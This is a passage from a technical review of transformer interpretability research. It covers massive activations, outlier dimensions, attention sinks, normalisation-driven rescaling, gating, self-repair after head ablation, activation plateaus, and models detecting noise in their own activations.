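Softmax therefore explains much of why one token, usually the first, develops massive activations. Heads need a sink, the sink collects gradients, and a long vector both marks the token and weakens those gradients. Standard normalisation is also necessary, since models with other kinds of normalisation have sinks without massive activations. The best candidates for explaining outlier dimensions at ordinary tokens are instead Adam and the separate normalisation gains. GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink logit, may be an example of these separate causes, if Qiu and colleagues are right that it has outlier dimensions but no massive activations.

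## What do extreme activations do, and what cancels them?

Extreme activations mainly serve to scale down other activations. One huge entry inflates the denominator of a normalisation step, which shrinks all the other entries, while learned weights keep the huge entry itself from having much effect. Near the end of the network, a few blocks subtract massive activations from the residual stream. Models with another way to scale signals down can do without the most extreme values, with little or no loss in performance.

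### Disabling outlier dimensions in a trained model

Early evidence that extreme values matter came from removing them. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for dimensions whose LayerNorm parameters were unusual in many layers of BERT-type models. BERT applies LayerNorm to the output of every layer, where it multiplies each dimension by a gain and adds a learned constant. BERT-base has two such dimensions, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and constants to zero in all 12 layers changes only 48 of the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but it nearly doubles the loss:

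| Model | Original loss | Outlier dimensions disabled | Same number of random dimensions disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 4.53 | 2.31 |
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.93 | 2.28 |
| Multilingual BERT | 1.93 | 6.92 | 1.96 |
| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 7.85 | 2.00 |

The size of the parameters doesn't fully explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the 24 largest gains in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with the matching constants, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the same dimension in every layer did the most damage.

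BERT relied on these two outlier dimensions, but a short period of fine-tuning was enough for it to learn to manage largely without them. On a test of sentence similarity, disabling both after fine-tuning lowered the score by 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered it by only 1.6. Across all nine tests, disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.9 points.

The effect was weaker in GPT-2. Disabling one outlier dimension in the 770-million-parameter version raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once raised perplexity more than 300-fold.

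These experiments don't show what the outlier dimensions do, because zeroing a huge coordinate removes whatever information it carried and also lowers the divisor in the next normalisation, which makes all the other coordinates larger.

### How a huge value turns down the rest

Qiu and colleagues argue that trained models make use of this change in the divisor, which they call outlier-driven rescaling. RMSNorm turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02). Without the outlier, the last three entries would be 1, so the outlier makes them about 50 times smaller. If the learned gain is 0.006 for the first coordinate and 1 for the others, the first entry drops to 0.012, and the next block receives the weakened signal with almost no trace of the outlier.

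The small gain is essential. When all the gains are 1, RMSNorm gives every token's vector the same length, so no token can send a weaker signal than another. A coordinate that counts fully in the divisor but hardly appears in the output makes the signal strength adjustable:

| First coordinate | Ordinary entries after RMSNorm | First entry after a gain of 0.006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
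| 10 | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.012 |

Qiu and colleagues also prove a general limit. Let r be the size of the outlier divided by the length of the whole vector, g_max the largest gain, and ε the outlier's gain divided by g_max. The output y then satisfies

RMS(y) ≤ g_max · √((1 − r²) + ε²r²)

Before applying its gains, RMSNorm rescales the activation vector so that its squared entries sum to a fixed value. The outlier takes a share r² of that sum, which leaves 1 − r² for all the other entries.

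The formula helps explain why the outliers are so large. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, a single outlier is only one of the 4,096 values that the formula combines. If the other values have a typical size of 1, an outlier of 64 reduces them by only 29%. Reducing them tenfold takes an outlier of about 640.

The gains in trained models fit this account. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that most gains stayed close to 1, but the gain for dimension 304, the model's outlier dimension, fell as low as 0.004. BERT-base fits less well. Its gain for dimension 381 is among the ten smallest of 768 in every layer, but its gain for dimension 308 is the largest in layers 8 to 11. But BERT normalises the residual stream itself, so its gains also set the values that the stream carries forward.

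Rescaling depends on the length of the whole vector, as McClendon and colleagues note for the gradient argument, so it doesn't obviously require one extreme coordinate. But each gain in RMSNorm scales one coordinate, so an outlier is easiest to cancel when it occupies only one. This may be part of why Kaul and colleagues saw much higher kurtosis in models with a separate gain for each dimension.

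### The same arithmetic in attention

An attention sink does to tokens what an outlier dimension does to coordinates. Suppose that a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector close to zero. If o₋ₛ is the output that the head would produce without the sink, the actual output is

o = 0.9 · vₛ + 0.1 · o₋ₛ ≈ 0.1 · o₋ₛ

The other tokens' combined contribution is a tenth of what it would have been. Qiu and colleagues set out the parallel as follows:

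| | Attention sink | Outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Softmax | RMSNorm |
| What it shrinks | The weights of other tokens | The other coordinates |
| What keeps its own effect small | A short value vector | A small gain |
| Learned parameter that can replace it | A sink logit or extra key | A scaling vector before RMSNorm |
| Gate that can replace it | Gated attention | Gated normalisation |

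An and colleagues had already proposed this interpretation for attention. In LLaMA2-7B, they found that the attention on outlier tokens varied from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens, so a sink can reduce a head's output by different amounts in different contexts. They called this a context-aware scaling factor.

To separate scaling from other possible functions, they trained five small GPT-2 models. The first was standard. The second added a fixed learned vector to the attention output. The third added a learned vector whose strength depended on the context, without changing the original attention weights. The fourth put an extra learned key and value inside the softmax, where the key could take weight from the real tokens. The fifth multiplied the attention output by a learned factor that depended on the input. Only the fourth and fifth models prevented extreme activations.

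The most useful comparison is between the third and fourth models, because both can add a context-dependent vector but only the fourth can also shrink the real tokens' contributions. The models therefore seem to need the shrinking, not the added vector.

The model with an explicit scaling factor reached a perplexity of 26.95, against 27.24 for the standard model, so losing its outliers did not worsen its perplexity. It was also far easier to compress, since storing the weights in 8 bits raised its perplexity only to 29.22, compared with 93.44 for the standard model.

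### Blocking or replacing the rescaling during training

Qiu and colleagues tested their account on 2-billion-parameter models, each trained on 120 billion tokens. In some, they clipped the residual stream, capping its values at a fixed limit throughout training. In others, they replaced RMSNorm with DynamicTanh, which has no shared divisor. They also added gated attention and GatedNorm, which multiplies the output of each RMSNorm by learned, input-dependent factors between 0 and 1.

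| Model | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipping at 100 | – | Training diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, gated DynamicTanh | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

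Blocking the rescaling made the models worse, and gates undid most of the harm. Replacing normalisation raised perplexity by almost 30%, but clipping at 1,000 raised it by only 0.6%. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised it by only 0.3%. Differences this small might partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

The usual feed-forward block, SwiGLU, can produce very large outputs. Replacing its activation function with a sigmoid, which never exceeds 1, cut the peak from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss to 1.975. In models with both kinds of gate, however, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU (1.948 against 1.951). SwiGLU's usual advantage may therefore come partly from its ability to produce outliers, which no longer helps once the model has gates.

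Qiu and colleagues also showed that a model can create outliers with its parameters instead of storing them in the residual stream. They multiplied the stream by a learned vector just before RMSNorm, so that a moderate value could become a large one inside the normalisation. With gated attention, this reduced the peak activation from 2,800 to 640 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.954. In the 24.6-billion-parameter version, the learned vector multiplied dimension 1326 by as much as 7.19, and the gain after normalisation then reduced the same dimension to 0.06 of its size.

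GatedNorm removes the need for this detour. It adds about 0.2% to the parameter count of the 2-billion-parameter model. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. The gain furthest from 1 in that model was 0.73 with GatedNorm, while the baseline had a gain of 0.004. When weights and activations were stored in 4 bits, the average score was 53.4 with GatedNorm and 50.9 without it.

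GatedNorm's improvement in accuracy is not in itself evidence for the rescaling account, because its separate factor for each coordinate lets it do much more than an outlier, which turns down all the other coordinates together. A version with one factor per token, which is a better comparison, reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as GatedNorm did. Its final performance was close to the baseline, as we would expect if outlier dimensions mainly set one overall strength for each token.

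### Which outliers remain in Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS?

If sinks and outlier dimensions rescale different things, replacing one should leave the other in place. Qwen3-Next, which has gates in its attention but not in its normalisation layers, fits this prediction. Its sinks are weaker than those of the other models Qiu and colleagues examined, and it has no prominent massive activations, but it still has an outlier dimension.

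In smaller experiments, a model with linear attention, which has no softmax, followed the same pattern. Its activations peaked at 510, compared with 6,000 for the baseline, but it still had outlier dimensions.

GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink logit, also fits if Qiu and colleagues are right that it has outlier dimensions but no massive activations. However, Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of 43,008 in GPT-OSS-20B, about 7,000 times the median of the same token's vector. The hundred largest values they recorded were within 2% of each other. Massive activations typically have such constant values, so the peak is harder to dismiss as a strong outlier dimension. Checking which tokens carry these values would settle whether they are massive activations.

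### What a massive activation adds to a sink

Massive activations can help give a sink the short value vector it needs to act as a no-op. The huge coordinates dominate the token's normalised vector, so if the value matrix gives them little weight, the value vector is short.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) assigns different roles to attention sinks and massive activations. Attention sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens by drawing attention away from them. Massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens, so that the heavy attention on the sink doesn't copy its content into them. In the paper's main intervention, suppressing massive activations weakened the sinks, but removing the sink's value vector restored them without bringing back the massive activations. Sinks therefore seem to depend more on the sink token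 having a harmless value vector than on massive activations.

This distinction helps explain why gates in different places have different effects. A gate on the value vectors can suppress the sink's value vector directly, so the model no longer needs a massive activation for that purpose, but its heads must still attend to something. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* cites an ablation in which a gate after the value projection cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A gate on each head's output removes the need for both the massive activation and the sink. Input-dependent gates of this kind removed most of both in the 7-billion-parameter models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues.

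The paper's own small models are less informative. An output gate cut their largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 but reduced attention to the first token by only 17%. Neither value reaches the usual threshold of 100 for a massive activation, and the gates were still mostly open.

### Later layers mostly ignore the extreme value, then subtract it

Every block that a massive activation passes through could in principle subtract it. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) investigates why the middle layers don't, using three Llama models and one Qwen3 model with 0.1 to 2.6 billion parameters. It counts a coordinate as massive if it ever exceeds five times the median of its token's vector. This test is much looser than the usual one, so some of the 5 to 10 coordinates found per model may be outlier dimensions.

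For each weight matrix that takes its input from the residual stream, they calculated how little it responds to coordinate k:

score = 1 / (1 + cₖ)

Here cₖ is the sum of the squared weights on coordinate k, divided by the average for all coordinates. A score of 0.5 means that the matrix responds to the coordinate as strongly as to an average one, and a score of 1 means that it ignores the coordinate completely. The table gives the range of typical scores across the four models and the squared weight to which they correspond:

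| Matrix | Score | Squared weight relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.70–0.78 | 28–43% |
| Query | 0.63–0.66 | 52–59% |
| Feed-forward input | 0.59–0.66 | 52–69% |
| Key | 0.53–0.59 | 69–89% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this pattern read-blindness. The term is too strong, because each score comes from the layer where the matrices downweighted that coordinate most, and even there they gave it a substantial part of the usual weight. But the pattern is very consistent in the value and feed-forward matrices, where almost every massive coordinate scored higher than almost every ordinary one.

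The order of the matrices also makes sense for an attention sink. Its key has to depend on the massive coordinates because they identify the sink, but its value should not. A second measure, based on the directions that each matrix maps to nearly zero, showed a strong effect for keys too, so the contrast may be less sharp than it appears in the table.

Small gains or small weights can suppress an extreme activation. RMSNorm multiplies coordinate k by its gain, and the next matrix multiplies the result by its weights for that coordinate, so the gain and weights affect the output only through their product. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the gains did much of the suppressing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that massive coordinates were still large after normalisation in their models, and attribute the suppression to the matrices.

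The matrices that write to the residual stream did not avoid the massive coordinates in this way. Blocks kept adding to them, and in the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model these updates tended to reinforce the existing value. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues argue that a block that barely responds to a coordinate can't correct that coordinate when it grows too large.

They then tried to prevent read-blindness by forcing the value matrices to respond equally to every direction. The peak fell only from 2,270 to 2,120, and perplexity barely changed (14.24 against 14.21). The query and feed-forward matrices still responded little to the massive coordinates. Freezing the feed-forward input matrices at random values that had no blind directions reduced the peak to 681, but the block could then no longer learn its inputs. So no single matrix explains why massive activations persist.

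Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that one or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel the massive activations by writing values of similar size and opposite sign to the same dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, most of the cancellation comes from the feed-forward block in layer 31 of 32. In Qwen2.5-14B, it is spread over four of the last seven blocks. The late feed-forward blocks have the same structure as the early ones that create massive activations, with unusually strong quadratic growth in a few dimensions. They presumably detect the affected tokens by their massive coordinates, since normalisation leaves little else in those vectors.

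Cancellation is probably useful because the model also has to predict the next token at the first position and at full stops. If a massive activation were still present there, the final RMSNorm would shrink the rest of the vector and leave little information for the prediction.

### How much rescaling does a model need?

The main challenge to Qiu and colleagues comes from Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose DynamicTanh model predicted text as well as their baseline.

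Learning rates may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at a peak rate of 0.0043, but their plain DynamicTanh model was stable only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003. Normalisation may therefore help mainly by allowing faster training. The studies also differ in model size and other settings, so a fair test would compare both designs over the same range of learning rates.

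Clipping is a weak test for two reasons. First, no gradient passes through a capped value to earlier layers, so clipping can harm training for reasons unrelated to rescaling. Second, clipping may not prevent rescaling. RMSNorm responds only to relative sizes, so an outlier of 10 among values of 0.01 has the same effect as one of 1,000 among values of 1. A model with a limit of 10 could still rescale by making its other values smaller.

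A gentler method, Su and colleagues' TWEO, avoids the damage by adding a penalty for very large activations to the training loss. It reduced peak activations from over 10,000 to below 20, and models trained in 8 bits with this penalty performed about as well as a standard 16-bit model. TWEO adds no gates, so even models with an ordinary architecture evidently don't need activations in the thousands. They may still use smaller outliers for rescaling.

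Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested whether a trained model still needs its normalisation layers to rescale each token. They used all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each token's own standard deviation with a fixed divisor, the average standard deviation over many tokens, so a huge coordinate could no longer shrink the others. Changing every layer at once ruined the models, so they changed one layer at a time and fine-tuned in between.

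The final models were slightly worse than models that had the same amount of fine-tuning with LayerNorm. On text like the fine-tuning data, the loss was 0.067 higher in the smallest model and 0.025 higher in the largest. Further fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference. As with BERT's outlier dimensions, the original network relied on the rescaling but could learn to replace most of it.

The first token changed most. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the length of its vector jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The researchers had added a penalty on differences in size between tokens, but they saw the same change without the penalty. The extreme length disappeared once it could no longer affect a divisor, as the rescaling account predicts. The sink rate fell much less, from 55% to 45%, because softmax was still in place.

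One form of rescaling had a measurable benefit. GPT-2's last feed-forward block contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. They lengthen the vector entering the final LayerNorm, which then divides by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between the scores and makes the prediction less confident. Disabling the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium made its predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions was 2.53 instead of 2.86.

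The largest model without LayerNorm also failed badly on some unusual texts. On the Pile, a varied text collection, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL. The medians were close (1.09 and 1.01), so a small number of texts caused nearly all of the difference. Without sequences containing tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data, such as certain control characters, the averages were 2.40 and 2.37. This is a single case, since the three smaller models showed no comparable failure, but it suggests that dividing each token's vector by its own size can protect a model from rare tokens, whose vectors might otherwise reach later layers at a size those layers have never handled.

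## Do other parts of the network correct unusual activations?

Other parts of the network do correct unusual activations to some extent. When researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network often restore some of its contribution, and small changes to a token's vector often barely affect the output. But several processes produce these effects, and most of the evidence comes from changes researchers made inside the model.

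### Later layers restore part of a disabled head's effect

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to make up for the loss of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. They started from a head's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, ignoring any influence on later components. They then replaced the head's output with its output on an unrelated text and measured the change in the logit:

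self-repair = Δlogit − Δdirect effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, from hardly restoring the logit to leaving it higher than before. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted the loss.

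Part of the repair needs no learned response at all. Removing a head usually shortens the token's final vector, so the last normalisation divides by a smaller number and everything else in the vector grows. If S is the original divisor, S′ is the new one and no other component changes,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · Δdirect effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor makes up for more than half of the head's lost effect. Outlier dimensions reduce signals through the same divisor, but here the rescaling is a side effect of the experiment.

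Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate of possibly 30% for normalisation's contribution to self-repair. They describe this figure both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect, which can be very different. If repair restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

Some of the rest comes from "erasure" neurons in late feed-forward blocks, which partly cancel what earlier components wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can provide much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last feed-forward block, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that compensate most change with the text.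 For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Erasure also has a role in undamaged models. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens become common in the last layers. They propose that these neurons sharpen the prediction by removing features that are no longer useful.

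### Does the network react to the damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components in "self-repair" are doing what they always do, although the name suggests that the network responds to a fault. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict.

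Instead of just disabling these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal λ from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value for a matching statement with the opposite answer. They then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. A component that switches on in an emergency should stay flat at first and then rise. For 68 of the 81, the contribution instead followed a roughly straight line:

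E(λ) = own + γλ

Of these, 52 had a negative slope γ, so they work as counterweights to the core neurons. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at λ = ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On this account, a counterweight's contribution opposes the core signal even in the undamaged model, and it shrinks when that signal is weakened.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect they checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the token's vector the way removing a head does.

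*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes what looks more like a reserve, with some attention heads contributing more when others are removed. GPT-2 small can complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the three main heads for this task lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57 logits. Most of the increase in their direct contribution remained when normalisation was held fixed.

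The two accounts are compatible if the backups follow Ahmad and colleagues' line. With own = 1.5 and γ = −1, a head contributes 0.5 normally and 1.5 when the main signal is gone, so it seems to switch on even though it follows the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues also tested this name task, and seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, all as counterweights. As Gong and colleagues removed more of the main heads, the backups' response grew step by step, which also fits a gradual response better than one that switches on only when the main heads fail.

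### Repair weakens in larger models

A general defence against faulty activations should work in large models too. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on the same kind of name task. They removed heads that together contributed about 0.8 logits to the lead of the correct name, and measured how much of that loss reached the output:

| Model size | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Share restored |
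|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models slightly overcorrected, while the two largest restored only a third of the loss. One reason is that certain heads lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict, and smaller models have more of this suppression to remove when the prediction weakens. In the smallest model, these heads subtract about 1.1 logits from the correct name's lead, compared with 0.2 in the largest. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models favour the answer too strongly in their middle layers and need a later correction, which larger models mostly don't need. If so, much of the repair in small models is a by-product of this correction.

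Backup heads still matter in the 12-billion-parameter model, where holding them at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. The evidence comes from only one task with fixed sentence patterns, so repair may scale differently on other tasks.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

Disabling a head removes its whole contribution, but researchers have also studied slight shifts to a token's vector. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) rotated the last token's vector early in GPT-2 small, keeping its length fixed. The prediction barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. A range like this, where the prediction stays nearly the same, is called an activation plateau.

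However, when the experiments started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the prediction changed immediately. The protection applies near vectors the model normally produces, but doesn't seem to extend to vectors that are already far from normal. This is a serious limitation for a supposed defence against outliers.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved step by step from one real vector A to another, B:

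x = A + α(B − A), with α going from 0 to 1

In one example, text A was "The house at the end of the street was very" and text B replaced "very" with "in". The output stayed close to A's output, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to B's. Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. Untrained models don't have them. The boundaries between regions became sharper with training, and were sharper in larger models across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Gemma was an exception in their tests, but later work found flat areas in Gemma-2-9B.

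Stable regions work like a digital circuit, which treats any voltage near zero as a 0 and any voltage near the top of its range as a 1. They remove small errors but make larger ones worse. If a disturbance pushes a vector just past the boundary of its region, the remaining layers move the output most of the way to the wrong answer.

### Feed-forward blocks produce the plateaus

Softmax could in principle create plateaus. If a head attends to two tokens and the first token's logit exceeds the second's by Δ, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). Moving Δ from −8 to −4 raises this weight only from 0.0003 to 0.018, while moving it from −2 to 2 raises it from 0.12 to 0.88. As Δ increases steadily, the weight therefore stays nearly flat, rises quickly and flattens again.

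But in *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large depended on the feed-forward layers rather than on attention. They repeated the interpolation while fixing the output of every attention block at its average over all the steps, and the plateaus hardly changed. When they fixed the feed-forward outputs instead, the plateaus disappeared. Normalisation isn't essential either, because the curves were almost identical in the version of GPT-2 Large from which Baroni and colleagues had removed LayerNorm. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper.

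This is strong evidence that a model can absorb small changes to a token's own vector without using attention. The interpolation changed the last token, which no other token can attend to, so it doesn't show how well attention protects a token from changes to another token's vector.

Plateaus might exist to correct errors. Many researchers think that models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The feature directions then overlap slightly, so each active feature creates faint false signals in others. A network computing with these features needs to suppress the false signals and let real ones through.

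Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by pushing vectors along directions that probably represent features, such as the average difference between sentences with "he" and "she". They also pushed along mixtures of two such directions, and fitted the edge of the plateau with

(u₁/t₁)ᵖ + (u₂/t₂)ᵖ = 1

Here u₁ and u₂ are the sizes of the push along each direction, and t₁ and t₂ are the sizes at which a push along one direction alone reaches the edge. If p is 2, the model tolerates mixtures and pure directions equally well. If p is larger, it tolerates mixtures better, as error correction requires.

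The median p was 2.3 for these feature directions and about 2.0 for random ones, and p was also above 2 in five other models. The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, a perturbation split equally between two equally sensitive directions needs to be only about 5% larger than one along a single direction to reach the edge of the plateau. The true effect may be stronger, because the directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the directions were moderately misaligned. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus might have another cause, such as a general robustness that models learn in training.

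Even if this is error correction, it would do little about most outlying tokens. An irrelevant word or a wrong label is represented by genuine features, which such a mechanism should preserve.

### Detecting noise is not the same as correcting it

Models can also detect disturbances to their own activations. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave a model two sentences and disturbed its activations in every layer for one of them. They used either dropout, which sets random entries to zero and enlarges the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each entry. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed.

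With strong enough disturbances, every model identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80% of the time, and the two Qwen3 models always did. When the researchers instead asked which sentence was about dogs, for example, accuracy stayed above 95% until the disturbance passed a threshold, so the models weren't just picking the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Without examples, only Qwen3-32B showed signs of this ability, and its answers depended heavily on the wording. At the highest noise level tested, it correctly chose "jitter" over "masking" 89.6% of the time, but "noise" over "dropout" only 15.5% of the time. After nine labelled pairs of examples, its average accuracy was above 70%.

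These results show that information about the disturbance reaches the model's answer, but not that the model uses it to restore the original activations. If anything, successful detection means that the network hasn't removed every trace of the noise. The model could also answer the questions about dogs correctly without correcting the activations, since an easy question may need only a small part of the sentence's information. A test for correction would check whether the disturbed vectors move back towards their normal values in later layers, and whether blocking the detection signal prevents this.

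### One mechanism or several?

The evidence favours several partial mechanisms over a single one. Plateaus survive without LayerNorm, whereas LayerNorm accounts for part of self-repair. The two effects also seem to change with model size in opposite directions. Stable regions became sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models, while self-repair became weaker in larger Pythia models. A single mechanism would be hard to reconcile with both trends, but the comparison is only suggestive because the model families and tasks differ.

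Recovery from corrupted text may have a different explanation. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers on clean number sequences, and the models could often continue sequences with corrupted entries. They had no feed-forward blocks, so whatever creates plateaus in GPT-2 Large can't explain this. The uncorrupted numbers may simply contain enough information to work out the pattern.

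It is less clear how much the internal effects help with natural disturbances. Rushing and Nanda warn that disabling a head can put a network in a state that no real text would produce, so some apparent repair may be an accident of the method. Quantisation is a more realistic test because it introduces rounding errors into models that people use. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of selected heads in 4 bits, 55% of the damage to those heads' contributions reached the output in the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest. The networks therefore compensated for some of the damage from rounding errors, but for little of it in the largest model.

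An outlying token is a different problem, because nothing has gone wrong inside the network. If a typing error turns "very" into "in", the model computes a normal vector for "in", and that vector can lie well inside a stable region. The later layers then dampen small changes to the wrong word's representation, just as they would have for the right word.
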